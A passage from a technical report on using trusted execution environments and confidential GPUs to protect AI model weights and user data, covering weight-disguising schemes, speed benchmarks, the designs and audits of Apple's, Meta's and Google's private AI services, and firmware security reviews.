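Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both columns and rows. Against it, the Collapse attack was only as accurate as an attack made without seeing the disguised weights. They tested the disguise only against the existing attack, not one redesigned to defeat it, and they do not claim it is secure in general. Given what happened to ArrowCloak, a developer should wait until other people have tried to break it. Splitting the model also saved less time than one might hope. In their prototype,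 one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU accounted for only about 5. The rest was spent disguising, moving and restoring data, although a better-engineered system would do this faster.

*MirageNet* (2026), a scheme for image models, adds decoy weights but still keeps precomputed noise in the TEE. It may therefore have the weakness that Saini and colleagues found, though they did not test MirageNet.

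MOSAIC, a July 2026 preprint, looks more promising because it tries to base its disguise on established hard problems. According to a short notice from zkSecurity, it handles models of around 70 billion parameters with almost their normal accuracy. A commenter there objected that one coding benchmark is weak evidence about errors that build up over long answers. MOSAIC's security argument will need the same scrutiny that ArrowCloak's received.

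Splitting a model shrinks the part that the TEE has to protect, but the secrecy of the weights then depends on how well the part outside the TEE is disguised, as well as on the hardware. A developer who uses one of these schemes has to trust new cryptography, and the schemes have a poor security record so far.

Some split systems avoid this risk because they do not hide the weights from the GPU. Slalom, which pioneered the approach in 2019, hides the user's data by adding noise to it. *SpliTEE* (2026) also protects the user's prompts, on a server whose operator already owns the model. Neither would protect the weights of a secret model that a developer installs at a hospital.

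### Where confidential GPUs remove the need to split

There is little reason left to split a model in a modern data centre, because a confidential GPU can hold the whole model in its protected memory. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a slowdown below 7% for most language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Smaller models may not even need a GPU. In *Fortify Your Foundations*, Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024) ran complete Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters inside SGX and TDX, less than 10% slower than on the same processor without protection. A GPU would still have been faster, but the TEE was not the bottleneck.

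On a customer's premises, the interposer attacks described earlier remain a threat even with a confidential GPU.

Phones, home computers and older servers mostly lack the option. Liu and colleagues note that mature support is largely limited to Nvidia's recent server chips. Phones may have an alternative. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes TZ-LLM, a system that decrypts a model's layers as they are needed and lets the TEE use the phone's AI chip through a small trusted driver. The weights stay encrypted outside the protected area, so their secrecy does not depend on obfuscating them in a form that a GPU can still compute with.

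## What benchmarks show about the cost in speed

Benchmarks of confidential GPUs show speed losses ranging from almost nothing to about half, sometimes on the same type of chip. Most of the variation comes from the software that runs the model and how much work the GPU gets at a time. Below, a loss of 10% means the protected server produces 10% fewer tokens per second than the same server without protection.

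### Where the time goes

Confidential computing barely slows arithmetic inside the GPU, because the GPU computes on plaintext in its own memory. On Nvidia's B300, Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays occur when data or commands enter or leave the chip.

Encrypting data and passing it through the bounce buffer cut the transfer rate to the GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second in Yin and Wang's tests. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that only about one processor core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, so adding threads does not help. Slower transfers delay loading a model but matter much less afterwards because the weights stay on the GPU.

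Protection adds a fixed delay to each command the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command starts one calculation. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 microseconds with it, regardless of the calculation's size.

Traffic between GPUs is the third source of slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that turning on Blackwell's link encryption cut bandwidth by 10–18% and made small messages take about four times as long.

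Confidential mode also reduces how much the CPU and GPU can work in parallel. An ordinary server starts copying the newest token and prepares the next step while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle between steps.

### Why larger batches help

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and each step produces one token for every request. If a step takes time t without protection and confidential mode adds c, the share of throughput lost is

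c / (t + c).

A bigger batch makes t longer, but the number of commands per step hardly changes, so c stays about the same.

Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on one B200 with eight requests at a time. A normal step took 4.51 milliseconds (t) and involved about 185 commands. At 12.25 extra microseconds per command, the added time per step (c) should be about 2.27 milliseconds, and they measured 2.28. The loss in speed was 2.28 / 6.79, or 34%. If a larger batch raised t to 15 milliseconds and c stayed the same, the loss would be 13%. At 45 milliseconds, it would be 5%.

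Engineers can also reduce c with CUDA graphs, a feature that records a sequence of commands once and replays it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a graph and 4% longer with one. Without a graph, it added about 20 microseconds per command, so the 12-microsecond rule probably understates the cost in some programs.

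Batching does not restore the lost parallel work. With the standard version of SGLang, a program for serving models, Qwen3-8B lost 34% of its throughput at 16 simultaneous requests and 39% at 64.

### Three studies of inference on one GPU

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, September 2025), a study led by ETH Zurich, compared CPU and GPU TEEs. The study used rented confidential and ordinary versions of an Azure machine with one H100 GPU and an AMD processor. Llama 2 7B, served with vLLM, had 4.4–7.5% lower throughput on the confidential version, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts.

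In tests of Llama 2 on a single Intel processor without a GPU, SGX added about 5–6% overhead and TDX about 6–11%, compared with running directly on the hardware. Part of the TDX overhead comes from using a virtual machine, which by itself adds 2–5%. Spreading the model over two processors raised the TDX overhead to 12–24%, because the link between them needs encryption and the software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

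The GPU was much faster, but the CPU was sometimes cheaper. At cloud prices of the time, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX for small batches, and the costs were equal at a batch size of 128. Intel supported the study and supplied hardware, but the finding is plausible because a small batch leaves most of an expensive GPU unused.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, part of Mozilla, reports a larger slowdown on a Google Cloud machine with one H100. The paper gives throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but these are percentages of the protected server's speed. As percentages of the ordinary server's speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

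The reported wait for the first token was also 22–28% longer with protection. Most of the wait was probably time in a queue, because Mistral was sent ten requests per second, while the same server completed at most about 1.5 per second in a second test. The average wait was 280 seconds without protection and 341 with it, so the increase mostly reflects lower throughput rather than slower reading of the prompt.

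The second test kept a fixed number of requests running. Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped speeding up at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without it. An operator who measured only a lightly loaded server could therefore buy too few GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, so they have an interest in reporting low figures. But their comparison is the most tightly controlled of the three. They used one physical machine with the same disks, model files and B200 GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential setting and whether the virtual machine ran under TDX. After they applied Nvidia's patches to SGLang, Qwen2.5-72B lost less than 1% of its speed across a range of loads. The largest loss for any combination of prompt and answer length was 6.5%.

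| | Chrapek and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | H100, 94 GB | H100, 80 GB | B200 |
| Processor | AMD | Intel with TDX | Intel with TDX |
| Serving software | vLLM 0.8.5 | Not named | SGLang and vLLM, some patched |
| Held fixed | Matching rented machine types | Rented machine type | Physical machine, disks and GPUs |
| Throughput lost | 4.4–7.5% | 15.0–17.5% | Under 1% patched, 34–39% standard |

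### Why the figures differ

Software explains most of the range in the B200 study, from a 39% loss to a 1% loss. The main patch copies each new token in a separate thread, so the program that schedules the work no longer has to wait. The two losses come from models of very different sizes, and a larger model would have lost less anyway. But Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected server.

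A single setting can affect how much protection slows a server. On a B300, Yin and Wang turned off a vLLM option that normally saves time by overlapping one step with the next. This raised the protected server's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The best unprotected server reached 4,522.

Confidential computing can slow a faster chip by a larger percentage, because the chip finishes its computation sooner while the time added by the protection stays the same. The same vLLM software lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell GPU, and about 26% on the B300.

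*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H200 under TDX lost 35–63% of its throughput, with the smallest loss at the largest batch. These losses are probably high because the tests used an 8-billion-parameter model, short prompts and an early version of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The figures may also be overstated. The smallest increase in the time between tokens is also 35%, which corresponds to about 26% fewer tokens per second, so the reported throughput losses appear to be percentages of the protected speed rather than the unprotected speed.

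The gap between the two H100 studies is harder to explain. They used different processors, models and loads, and Wang and colleagues took no detailed measurements inside the server that could identify the cause.

The lowest figures come mainly from companies that sell the technology. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells private AI inference. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), they found as little as 1% extra time per token with software adapted to confidential mode, but increases from about 30% to more than 100% with standard vLLM. The higher figures don't help Tinfoil sell its service. A 1–3% loss of throughput is credible for a carefully tuned server, but a team that only switches on confidential mode should plan for much more until it has tested its own workload. At a 3% loss, it needs 3% more GPUs to serve the same traffic,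 and at 39% it needs 64% more.

### Several GPUs

Operators split a model over several GPUs when it is too large or too slow on one. In tensor parallelism, each GPU calculates part of a layer. The GPUs then exchange and add up their results before starting the next layer, and confidential mode slows down every exchange.

Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, with patched software. Confidential computing slowed it by about 3% on eight B200 GPUs and by 1.5% on four. Four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as eight, so using all eight brought little benefit.

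Those figures are for answers of 2,048 tokens. With 256-token answers on eight GPUs, the loss rose to 14.4%. The GPUs must exchange a lot of data to read the prompt, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. A service that returns brief classifications would therefore lose more speed than one that writes long reports.

NVIDIA advertises that confidential computing keeps 98% of normal performance, based on tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on a B300 server with patched software. Its table shows losses of 1.0–7.5%, and only two of the 14 throughput results reach 98%. The slowdown was much larger when Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unmodified vLLM. Time per token rose by 118% for a single short request and by 49% for 32 long ones.

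Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining multi-GPU loss to encryption on the links. Verma and Drean's measurements suggest that encryption explains only part of it. Each small exchange took 10–15 microseconds longer on Blackwell, but also 9–13 microseconds longer on Hopper, which does not encrypt those links. Blackwell also can no longer use the switches between the GPUs to add up the results, because the switches are outside the trusted boundary and so cannot work on plaintext.

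### Training

Training uses the links more heavily because the GPUs have to combine their updates repeatedly. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 11–13% longer for two models in their recommended configurations. Each step for a 41-billion-parameter model went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. With FP8, a more compact number format, the increase was 24%. FP8 shortened the calculations but not the communication, so communication took up a larger share of each step.

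Verma and Drean measured bigger losses. Full training of Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s lost 18% of its throughput, and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s lost 21%. Training only a small LoRA adapter reduced throughput by 32% and 30%, respectively. An adapter requires less arithmetic but much of the same coordination, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the time.

Both results are far better than an earlier forecast. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that training on four GPUs would take 8.68 times as long on average. No suitable Nvidia driver was available, so they imitated the link encryption with their own software on the GPUs. Their estimate shows how much sending many small encrypted messages can slow training, but the measurements on real hardware have replaced it.

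### Start-up, debugging and engineering effort

A server can have good throughput and still be slow to start. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59-gigabyte model, into a confidential B300 with vLLM's default loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by running eight transfers in parallel, not counting some preparation that their loader does in advance. Slow loading matters most to operators who add servers when demand rises or who often switch models.

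Attestation adds little delay. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, though they ran the verifier on the same machine and stored Intel's certificates locally to avoid network delays. The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow individual requests.

Confidential mode makes it harder to find out why a server is slow. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, its Nsight Compute profiler does not work in any confidential mode. NVIDIA's operations guide lists another profiler, Nsight Systems, as blocked. Asad and Grunseid could run it, but it switched off its GPU tracing. Confidential mode also restricts the GPU's precise timers. This gave misleading results to software that times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, until engineers switched it to a different clock.

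Operators can still watch the CPU and the total output, but these measurements can be misleading too. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload whose actual loss was 2%, because a previous test had left the GPU in a bad state. They rebooted before every later measurement.

Customers can run their programs in confidential mode without rewriting them, as Nvidia says, but getting close to normal speed took patches to the serving software, and some calculations need new code because they rely on the switches' shortcut. Large services also lose direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data moving between servers has to go through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid describe this problem but do not measure it. TDISP, which lets the GPU do without the bounce buffer, should remove some of this work once the hardware and drivers support it.

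### What a speed test cannot show

These benchmarks provide no evidence about security. A server vulnerable to an attack such as Mior could produce the same results as one that is not. Asad and Grunseid assume that the protection works and measure only how much it slows the workload. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off. Schambach and colleagues skipped part of the attestation check because their processor was a pre-production model.

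## What deployed systems show

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service in which phones send private data to servers, where the company itself should not be able to read it. The designs and audits of these services show what happens when a company builds a whole product on confidential computing. All three are meant to protect users' data, and there is much less public evidence about systems that protect model weights.

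The comparison below is based on the companies' own documents: Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). For Google, it also uses an audit by the security company NCC Group, reported in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025).

| Service | Hardware | Who checks the server's software | What outsiders can inspect |
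|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own servers | Apple's chips | The user's device, against a public log | Every production build, some source code |
| Apple, on Google Cloud | Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | The user's device | Every build (promised), source code of the host software |
| Meta | AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia H100 | The user's phone, against a log at Cloudflare | Programs, for eligible researchers |
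| Google | AMD SEV-SNP, Google's own AI chips | Google's internal systems | Hashes of the programs |

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, handles requests that need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple wants to keep its own staff out of the servers, even administrators fixing an outage, so the servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging and can export only a fixed set of operating metrics.

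Before sending anything to a server, an iPhone checks that the server's measurement appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one unnoticed. If Apple installed an unlisted program on a server, phones would refuse to use that server. Apple could still list a malicious program, but it has promised to publish every build within 90 days of listing it. A program that copied prompts might therefore run for up to three months before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

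Intel and AMD exclude most physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple plans for a skilled attacker with physical access to a server. It takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine, then checks the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent examination of these controls.

Someone who has broken into one server should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. An outside company's relay hides the phone's network address, the routing information carries no identity, and the phone encrypts each request for only a few servers. Suppose each request went to 5 servers picked at random from 1,000 (made-up numbers). One compromised server could then decrypt any given request with a probability of 0.5%. Over 100 requests, the chance that it could decrypt at least one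 would be

1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

So the scheme works well against an attacker who wants one particular person's data, and much less well against one who will take anybody's.

Users still have to trust Apple as a manufacturer, since it designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the iPhone software that checks them.

They also depend on Apple's published software being sound. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026), by the security company Sentry, described a flaw in a server's start-up program. The program unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside, so an archive could put files almost anywhere on the server with full administrator rights. A function that should have validated the configuration was empty, and the check on each archive's hash was optional. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that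 Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found the flaw. Selmanaj used it to redirect a server's operating data to an outside machine. An attacker would need to control the server's start-up configuration, which suggests that an insider is more likely than an outsider to exploit the flaw.

The flaw was in the software Apple had published, so a phone comparing measurements would not have detected it. But publication also allowed Selmanaj to examine the software, using a research kit that runs a real server image in a virtual machine. According to AppleInsider, the top reward for such finds is $1 million.

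In June 2026, Apple announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres. In addition to using confidential computing there, Apple counts the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base and wants outsiders to be able to inspect them too. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose. Making the host open to inspection is a sensible response, because nearly all the software attacks described earlier started from a hostile host.

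Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service. For the most sensitive components, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. These measures should make it harder for an attacker with one stolen Intel key, as in TEE.fail, to pass off their own server as one of Apple's. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so the earliest users may not have had all of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple and Google have not disclosed which regions are involved.

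### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's service summarises unread WhatsApp messages and suggests wording for new ones. It is meant to stop Meta, WhatsApp and the companies that carry the traffic from reading the messages. The phone checks AMD's signature, rejects old firmware, and requires proof that Cloudflare has logged the server's programs. Meta says the log lacks the tree of hashes that would make later changes easy to detect, so users have to trust Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

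Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. The log contains their hashes, which can show that a model has changed but not how it behaves. Users can turn on a report of what their phone sent and the attestation evidence it received.

The search feature deliberately sends data out of the TEE. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query, which Meta's ordinary servers receive as plain text and pass to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters per prompt, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave the TEE each time. The queries don't include the user's identity, and users can read them afterwards or turn search off.

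These features do share data when search is on. Elsewhere in the same document, however, Meta claims that they share no data with anyone, so prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the model reads) can't expose messages. Yet Meta also gives prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

Meta's claim that defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors is too strong. Staleus forged measurements on AMD processors without AMD's help, and the attacker needed only control of the hypervisor, which Meta has. Firmware fixes and the phone's version check reduce this risk. The October 2026 design still ties reports to connections using a method that failed in the formal analysis of attested TLS.

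Meta commissioned two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the message summaries. That audit took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider, and found another 21 issues, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

One of the serious issues was that the measurement did not cover the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has, so a malicious hypervisor could have invented a device with permission to read the virtual machine's memory. Another affected the check on v in the clinic's exchange. The phone used the firmware version that the server reported, when it should have used the one in AMD's certificate. The reports also lacked the clinic's random number n, so an attacker who stole a server's keys once could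 have impersonated that server indefinitely.

According to Trail of Bits, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly fixed four, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. The serious issues above were mistakes in how Meta used the hardware, and each could have let an attacker present a report that the phone accepted.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's service runs Gemini models for phone features that need sensitive data. The surrounding programs run in AMD confidential virtual machines. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and Google says their protection is comparable to a typical TEE's. Administrators can't log in, and an outside relay hides users' IP addresses.

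In Google's design, the phone does much less of the checking than in Apple's or Meta's. Anderson and colleagues explain that the phone sends data only to a server that can use a certain secret key, and Google's internal systems verify a server's attestation before allowing it to use that key. Phone owners can see when their device uses the service. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

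The auditors spent 100 person-days and concluded that users get strong protection from rogue employees. They warned that data could still be exposed if Google "as a whole organization, decides to do so", for instance by having its central system authorise a modified server. They consider this power unavoidable because Google builds the chips. That is true of the chips, but Google could make a modified program harder to hide by letting phones check measurements against its public ledger, as Apple's phones do. The audit excluded the AMD platform, so it provides no evidence about how well that platform would resist a hostile host.

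### Independent providers

Some smaller companies sell confidential inference as their main product. Unmitigated Risk describes Confer, a chat service by Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal. Confer does all its processing inside a TEE, and attestation lets users check that the provider can't read their conversations. Tinfoil, whose speed tests appeared in the previous section, offers protected containers where customers can run their own programs.

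Neither company makes processors, so a dishonest provider could read a conversation only by breaking the TEE, slipping a flaw into the attested software or getting help from a chip maker. Apple makes its own chips and could in principle certify a rigged one. Customers still have to trust the hardware makers and whoever has physical access to the servers.

Apple's and Meta's apps check attestation automatically, but a business that rents a protected server often has to set up the check itself. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, cited by Unmitigated Risk, 84% of respondents named validating attestation as their top challenge.

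### Weights on other people's machines

Meta and Google run their own models on their own servers, so their systems aren't meant to hide the weights from the operator. Apple's expansion is a partial exception because it puts Apple's models in Google's data centres. But Apple's announcement covers protections only for user data, and Google helped build those models.

Leading AI companies have disclosed little about using TEEs to protect their model weights. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic is the most detailed public description, and Anthropic presented its own system as early research. OpenAI said in 2025 that its long-term plans included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which concerns users' data rather than weights. Neither company described a production system that relies on a TEE to keep its weights secret.

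Nvidia has published a fuller plan for installing proprietary models on customers' machines, which Unmitigated Risk dates to March 2026. In the version for containers, NVIDIA runs each group of containers in its own small virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system. NVIDIA divides the responsibilities roughly as follows:

| Party | Controls | Should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights and the conditions for releasing their key | The customer's stored data or operating logs |
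| Customer | What data goes in, what the system logs and keeps | Readable weights or their key |
| Operator of the machines | Hardware, network and start-up | Readable weights, their key or decrypted memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements and key service | Control of the host, by default |

A hospital that runs the model in its own building may be both the customer and the operator. The design should stop its administrators from copying the weights from disk or memory with ordinary tools. But Nvidia's threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, so the hospital could still fit an interposer.

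Nvidia's list of partners includes server makers, such as Dell and Lenovo, and several security companies, but none of the leading AI developers. The plan is good evidence that the parts can work together, but not that any developer is willing to trust them with its best model.

### Auditing a model without receiving its weights

AI developers rarely let outside auditors examine their weights, largely because they fear leaks. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an audit run inside a TEE. The developer loads its weights, the auditor adds its tests, and only results that both sides have agreed on come out. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the developer.

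In June 2026, Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, measured how much confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs on Tinfoil's platform. It tested the model with and without vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between its layers. Confidential mode slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool attached. Most of the difference between these two slowdowns arose because the tool can't work with CUDA graphs.

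This was closer to a trial of the method than an audit of a secret model. GLM-5.1 belongs to a family of openly published models, and McCann-Sayles and Verma don't name any company that supplied confidential weights.

Attestation can show the auditor and the developer that the TEE is running the software they agreed on. If that software also checks a hash of the weights, the auditor knows which weights produced the results. The auditor still has to trust that the developer serves the same weights to the public, unless the public service attests to the same hash.

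The developer, for its part, has to worry about what the auditor takes away. Suppose the auditor may export the numbers that enter and leave one layer, y = Wx, and each x has d entries. Every token the model reads provides one pair of x and y. With d such pairs as the columns of two grids, X and Y,

Y = WX, so W = YX⁻¹,

provided that no column of X is a combination of the others. If d is 8,000, one long document could be enough to calculate the layer's weights, apart from rounding errors. The TEE wouldn't prevent this, because both sides have allowed the export. Pour Demain's design includes controls that restrict and monitor exports, and for this kind of access they matter as much as the hardware.

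The developer must also trust Tinfoil's software, the chip makers and the people with access to the GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma add that even the size of a model's weights can be sensitive, and ordinary encryption doesn't hide it.

### Why a clean record would prove little

Even if nobody had reported weights being stolen from a TEE, that would be weak evidence that TEEs keep weights safe. An attack such as DDRop may leave no trace, and neither the thief nor an embarrassed owner has much reason to publicise a theft.

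Few valuable models have probably faced this test so far. Let N be the number of valuable models that depend on a TEE for their secrecy, s the chance that someone steals a given one within a year, and q the chance that a theft becomes public. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year without any known theft is

(1 − sq)ᴺ.

With N = 20, s = 10% and q = 10%, this comes to 82%, even though thieves would take two of the 20 models in an average year. These invented numbers show how a small N and a low q can make an unsafe system look safe.

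Thieves also tend to choose the easiest method. If they can get the weights through a stolen administrator account, as in the AWS example earlier, they don't have to get past the TEE's defences.

Audits and bounty programmes are better evidence because people are looking for failures, and at Meta and Apple they found serious ones. But they mostly examined the companies' own software, so their work provides much less evidence about flaws in the underlying processors and firmware.

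## What code reviews and expert judgement say about unpublished flaws

Every attack described so far is public because the people who found it chose to publish. An intelligence agency or criminal that finds a way into a TEE has no reason to publish it, so nobody can list the flaws they hold. The evidence is therefore indirect: how many flaws a competent team finds when it looks, how long flaws stay private even when the finders are honest, and how experts advise defending against an attacker who knows of a flaw the defender doesn't.

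### Four reviews of AMD and Intel firmware

Google rents out confidential virtual machines on both AMD and Intel processors, and it has reviewed both companies' code with their help.

| Review | What the team examined | Time | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and AMD, 2022 | Security processor firmware in third-generation EPYC chips | Several months | 19 |
| Google and Intel, 2023 | TDX 1.0, before release | Nine months | 10 |
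| Microsoft and Intel | TDX 1.5 | Four months | Several |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | TDX 1.5 | Five months | 5, plus 35 lesser weaknesses and suggestions |

The durations come from Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration*, SecurityWeek, Intel's report on the Microsoft review, and Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

Forshaw (2022) says the team reviewing AMD's firmware had the source code and production chips to test. The team found 19 issues, ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption, and AMD fixed them.

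*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the first TDX review, covered attacks from malicious hardware, boot firmware, hypervisors and other virtual machines. According to Google Project Zero (2023), Intel fixed all ten flaws found in the review before it released products with TDX. The worst, an error in handling interrupts, scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. SecurityWeek reports that Intel issued no CVE identifiers for the ten flaws, so counting CVEs would miss them.

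These reviews clearly made the products safer, but they are weaker evidence that few flaws remain. The RMPocalypse attack, published in 2025, worked on an EPYC 7313, which belongs to the generation Google had reviewed three years earlier. Either the reviewers missed the flaw or AMD introduced it in later firmware. Similarly, after Microsoft's researchers had spent four months on TDX 1.5, Google's researchers found a flaw that let a malicious host take full control of a customer's virtual machine.

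### A debug setting changed during a move

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes that flaw in detail. Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server, for example so that the operator can repair the first one. TDX 1.5 introduced live migration and a feature that lets a trust domain contain smaller virtual machines. Together they added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module.

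During a move, the module on the destination server imports the trust domain's settings in several pieces. It checks each setting as it arrives, and one rule is that a migratable domain must not have debugging switched on. But the host could interrupt the import between pieces and call a function meant for building new domains, which could switch debugging on. The module did not recheck the full set of settings at the end.

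With debugging on, the destination host could read the domain's private memory. The clinic's software might have verified the original server and sent the patient's record before the migration began. The host didn't need a second server, because it could start a migration from a machine to itself.

Intel's fix blocks the other function once an import has started. The flaw affected only domains that allowed migration, so customers could avoid it by checking the attestation report and refusing such domains. It scored 7.9, while the other four scored between 4.1 and 4.4 because they leaked only the TDX module's own memory.

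Swidowski and colleagues report no evidence that anyone had exploited the five flaws against Google's customers. This is reassuring about outside intruders, but less useful to customers who bought confidential computing because they distrust Google. The attacker they worry about would control the host, and the report comes from Google.

### Flaws in the part nobody had checked

The 2026 review left out several components. One was MigTD, a small virtual machine that checks the server at the other end of a migration and exchanges the keys that encrypt the move. The reviewers skipped it because it was not considered ready. They also had no source code for MCHECK, which verifies the platform's configuration and which they call "undocumented, closed source, and complex". The review also excluded leaks through memory access patterns and the SGX enclave that signs TDX attestation reports.

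Nine months after the review was published, Intel disclosed three critical flaws in MigTD, one of which could allow an attacker to run code remotely, according to a summary of Kovacs. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists one, with a score of 9.3, that lets an attacker bypass authentication by spoofing. This is serious because MigTD's job is to check that the other server is acceptable. The review had not declared MigTD secure, but a buyer who read only that Google had reviewed TDX 1.5 could easily have thought it had.

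A review can also find no major flaws in one layer of software while the layer beneath it has a serious one. In July 2025, NCC Group (2025) reported no major vulnerabilities in the TDX version of Confidential Space, a Google service for running programs on shared sensitive data. The migration flaw was in Intel's production code at the time. Finding it was not NCC Group's task, and it may not have affected Confidential Space, depending on whether migration was enabled. A customer therefore needs to know which layers a review covered as well as what it found.

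### What Gemini found in five hours

Google's team also used its Gemini models to look for flaws in TDX. The models were most useful for finding Spectre weaknesses, places in the code open to a transient execution attack. The reviewers gave Gemini 97 functions one at a time, with the relevant code and documentation. Each function took about three minutes, for a total of roughly five hours.

Gemini produced about 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. Many of the rest misunderstood the memory layout or described weaknesses that would be very hard to exploit. After about three days of sorting, the team had 16 distinct cases:

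- Intel had already fixed nine.
- Five were new, and led to three of the review's five CVEs.
- Two would be exploitable only on different hardware.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much earlier checks had missed. Of the 14 weaknesses that were real on current hardware, Intel had already caught

9 / 14 ≈ 64%.

If the 14 are a fair sample of all such weaknesses in the module, earlier work had missed about a third. The real share is probably higher, because weaknesses that are easy for one searcher to find tend to be easy for the next. The estimate also rests on a small sample, 14 cases of one type of flaw in one product.

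Gemini did less well with memory corruption and logic errors. It sometimes missed a safety check immediately before the line it flagged, and its wrong reports were plausible enough that ruling them out took a long time. Swidowski and colleagues had more success when a fresh session checked each report, because the original session tended to repeat its first answer.

The search mainly used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is well behind current models and couldn't process the whole TDX module at once, so a repeat today would probably find more. Google Project Zero notes that Intel publishes TDX source code, which lets attackers run the same kind of search. An attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while Intel has to find and fix all of them. However, Intel can also search code it hasn't published, its engineers know the hardware, and it can search before release.

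### How long a flaw stays private

Researchers normally tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish after a fix is available. The third column of the table below gives the shortest time each flaw could have been known privately, based on the published dates. The actual time may be longer, since the manufacturer needs time to write a fix.

| Flaw | Manufacturer knew by | Private for at least | Public |
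|---|---|---|---|
| AMD microcode loading | September 25, 2024 | 4 months | February 2025 |
| StackWarp, AMD | July 2025 | 5 months | January 2026 |
| Fabricked, AMD | August 2025 | 7 months | April 2026 |
| TDX 1.5 migration | September 2025 | 4 months | February 10, 2026 |
| Mior and Skyfall, AMD | August 12, 2026 | Almost 3 months | November 2026 |

The dates for the microcode flaw come from TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability*, and those for Fabricked come from Tom's Hardware. For StackWarp, Mior and Skyfall, the first date is when AMD released its first fix, as listed by The Hacker News.

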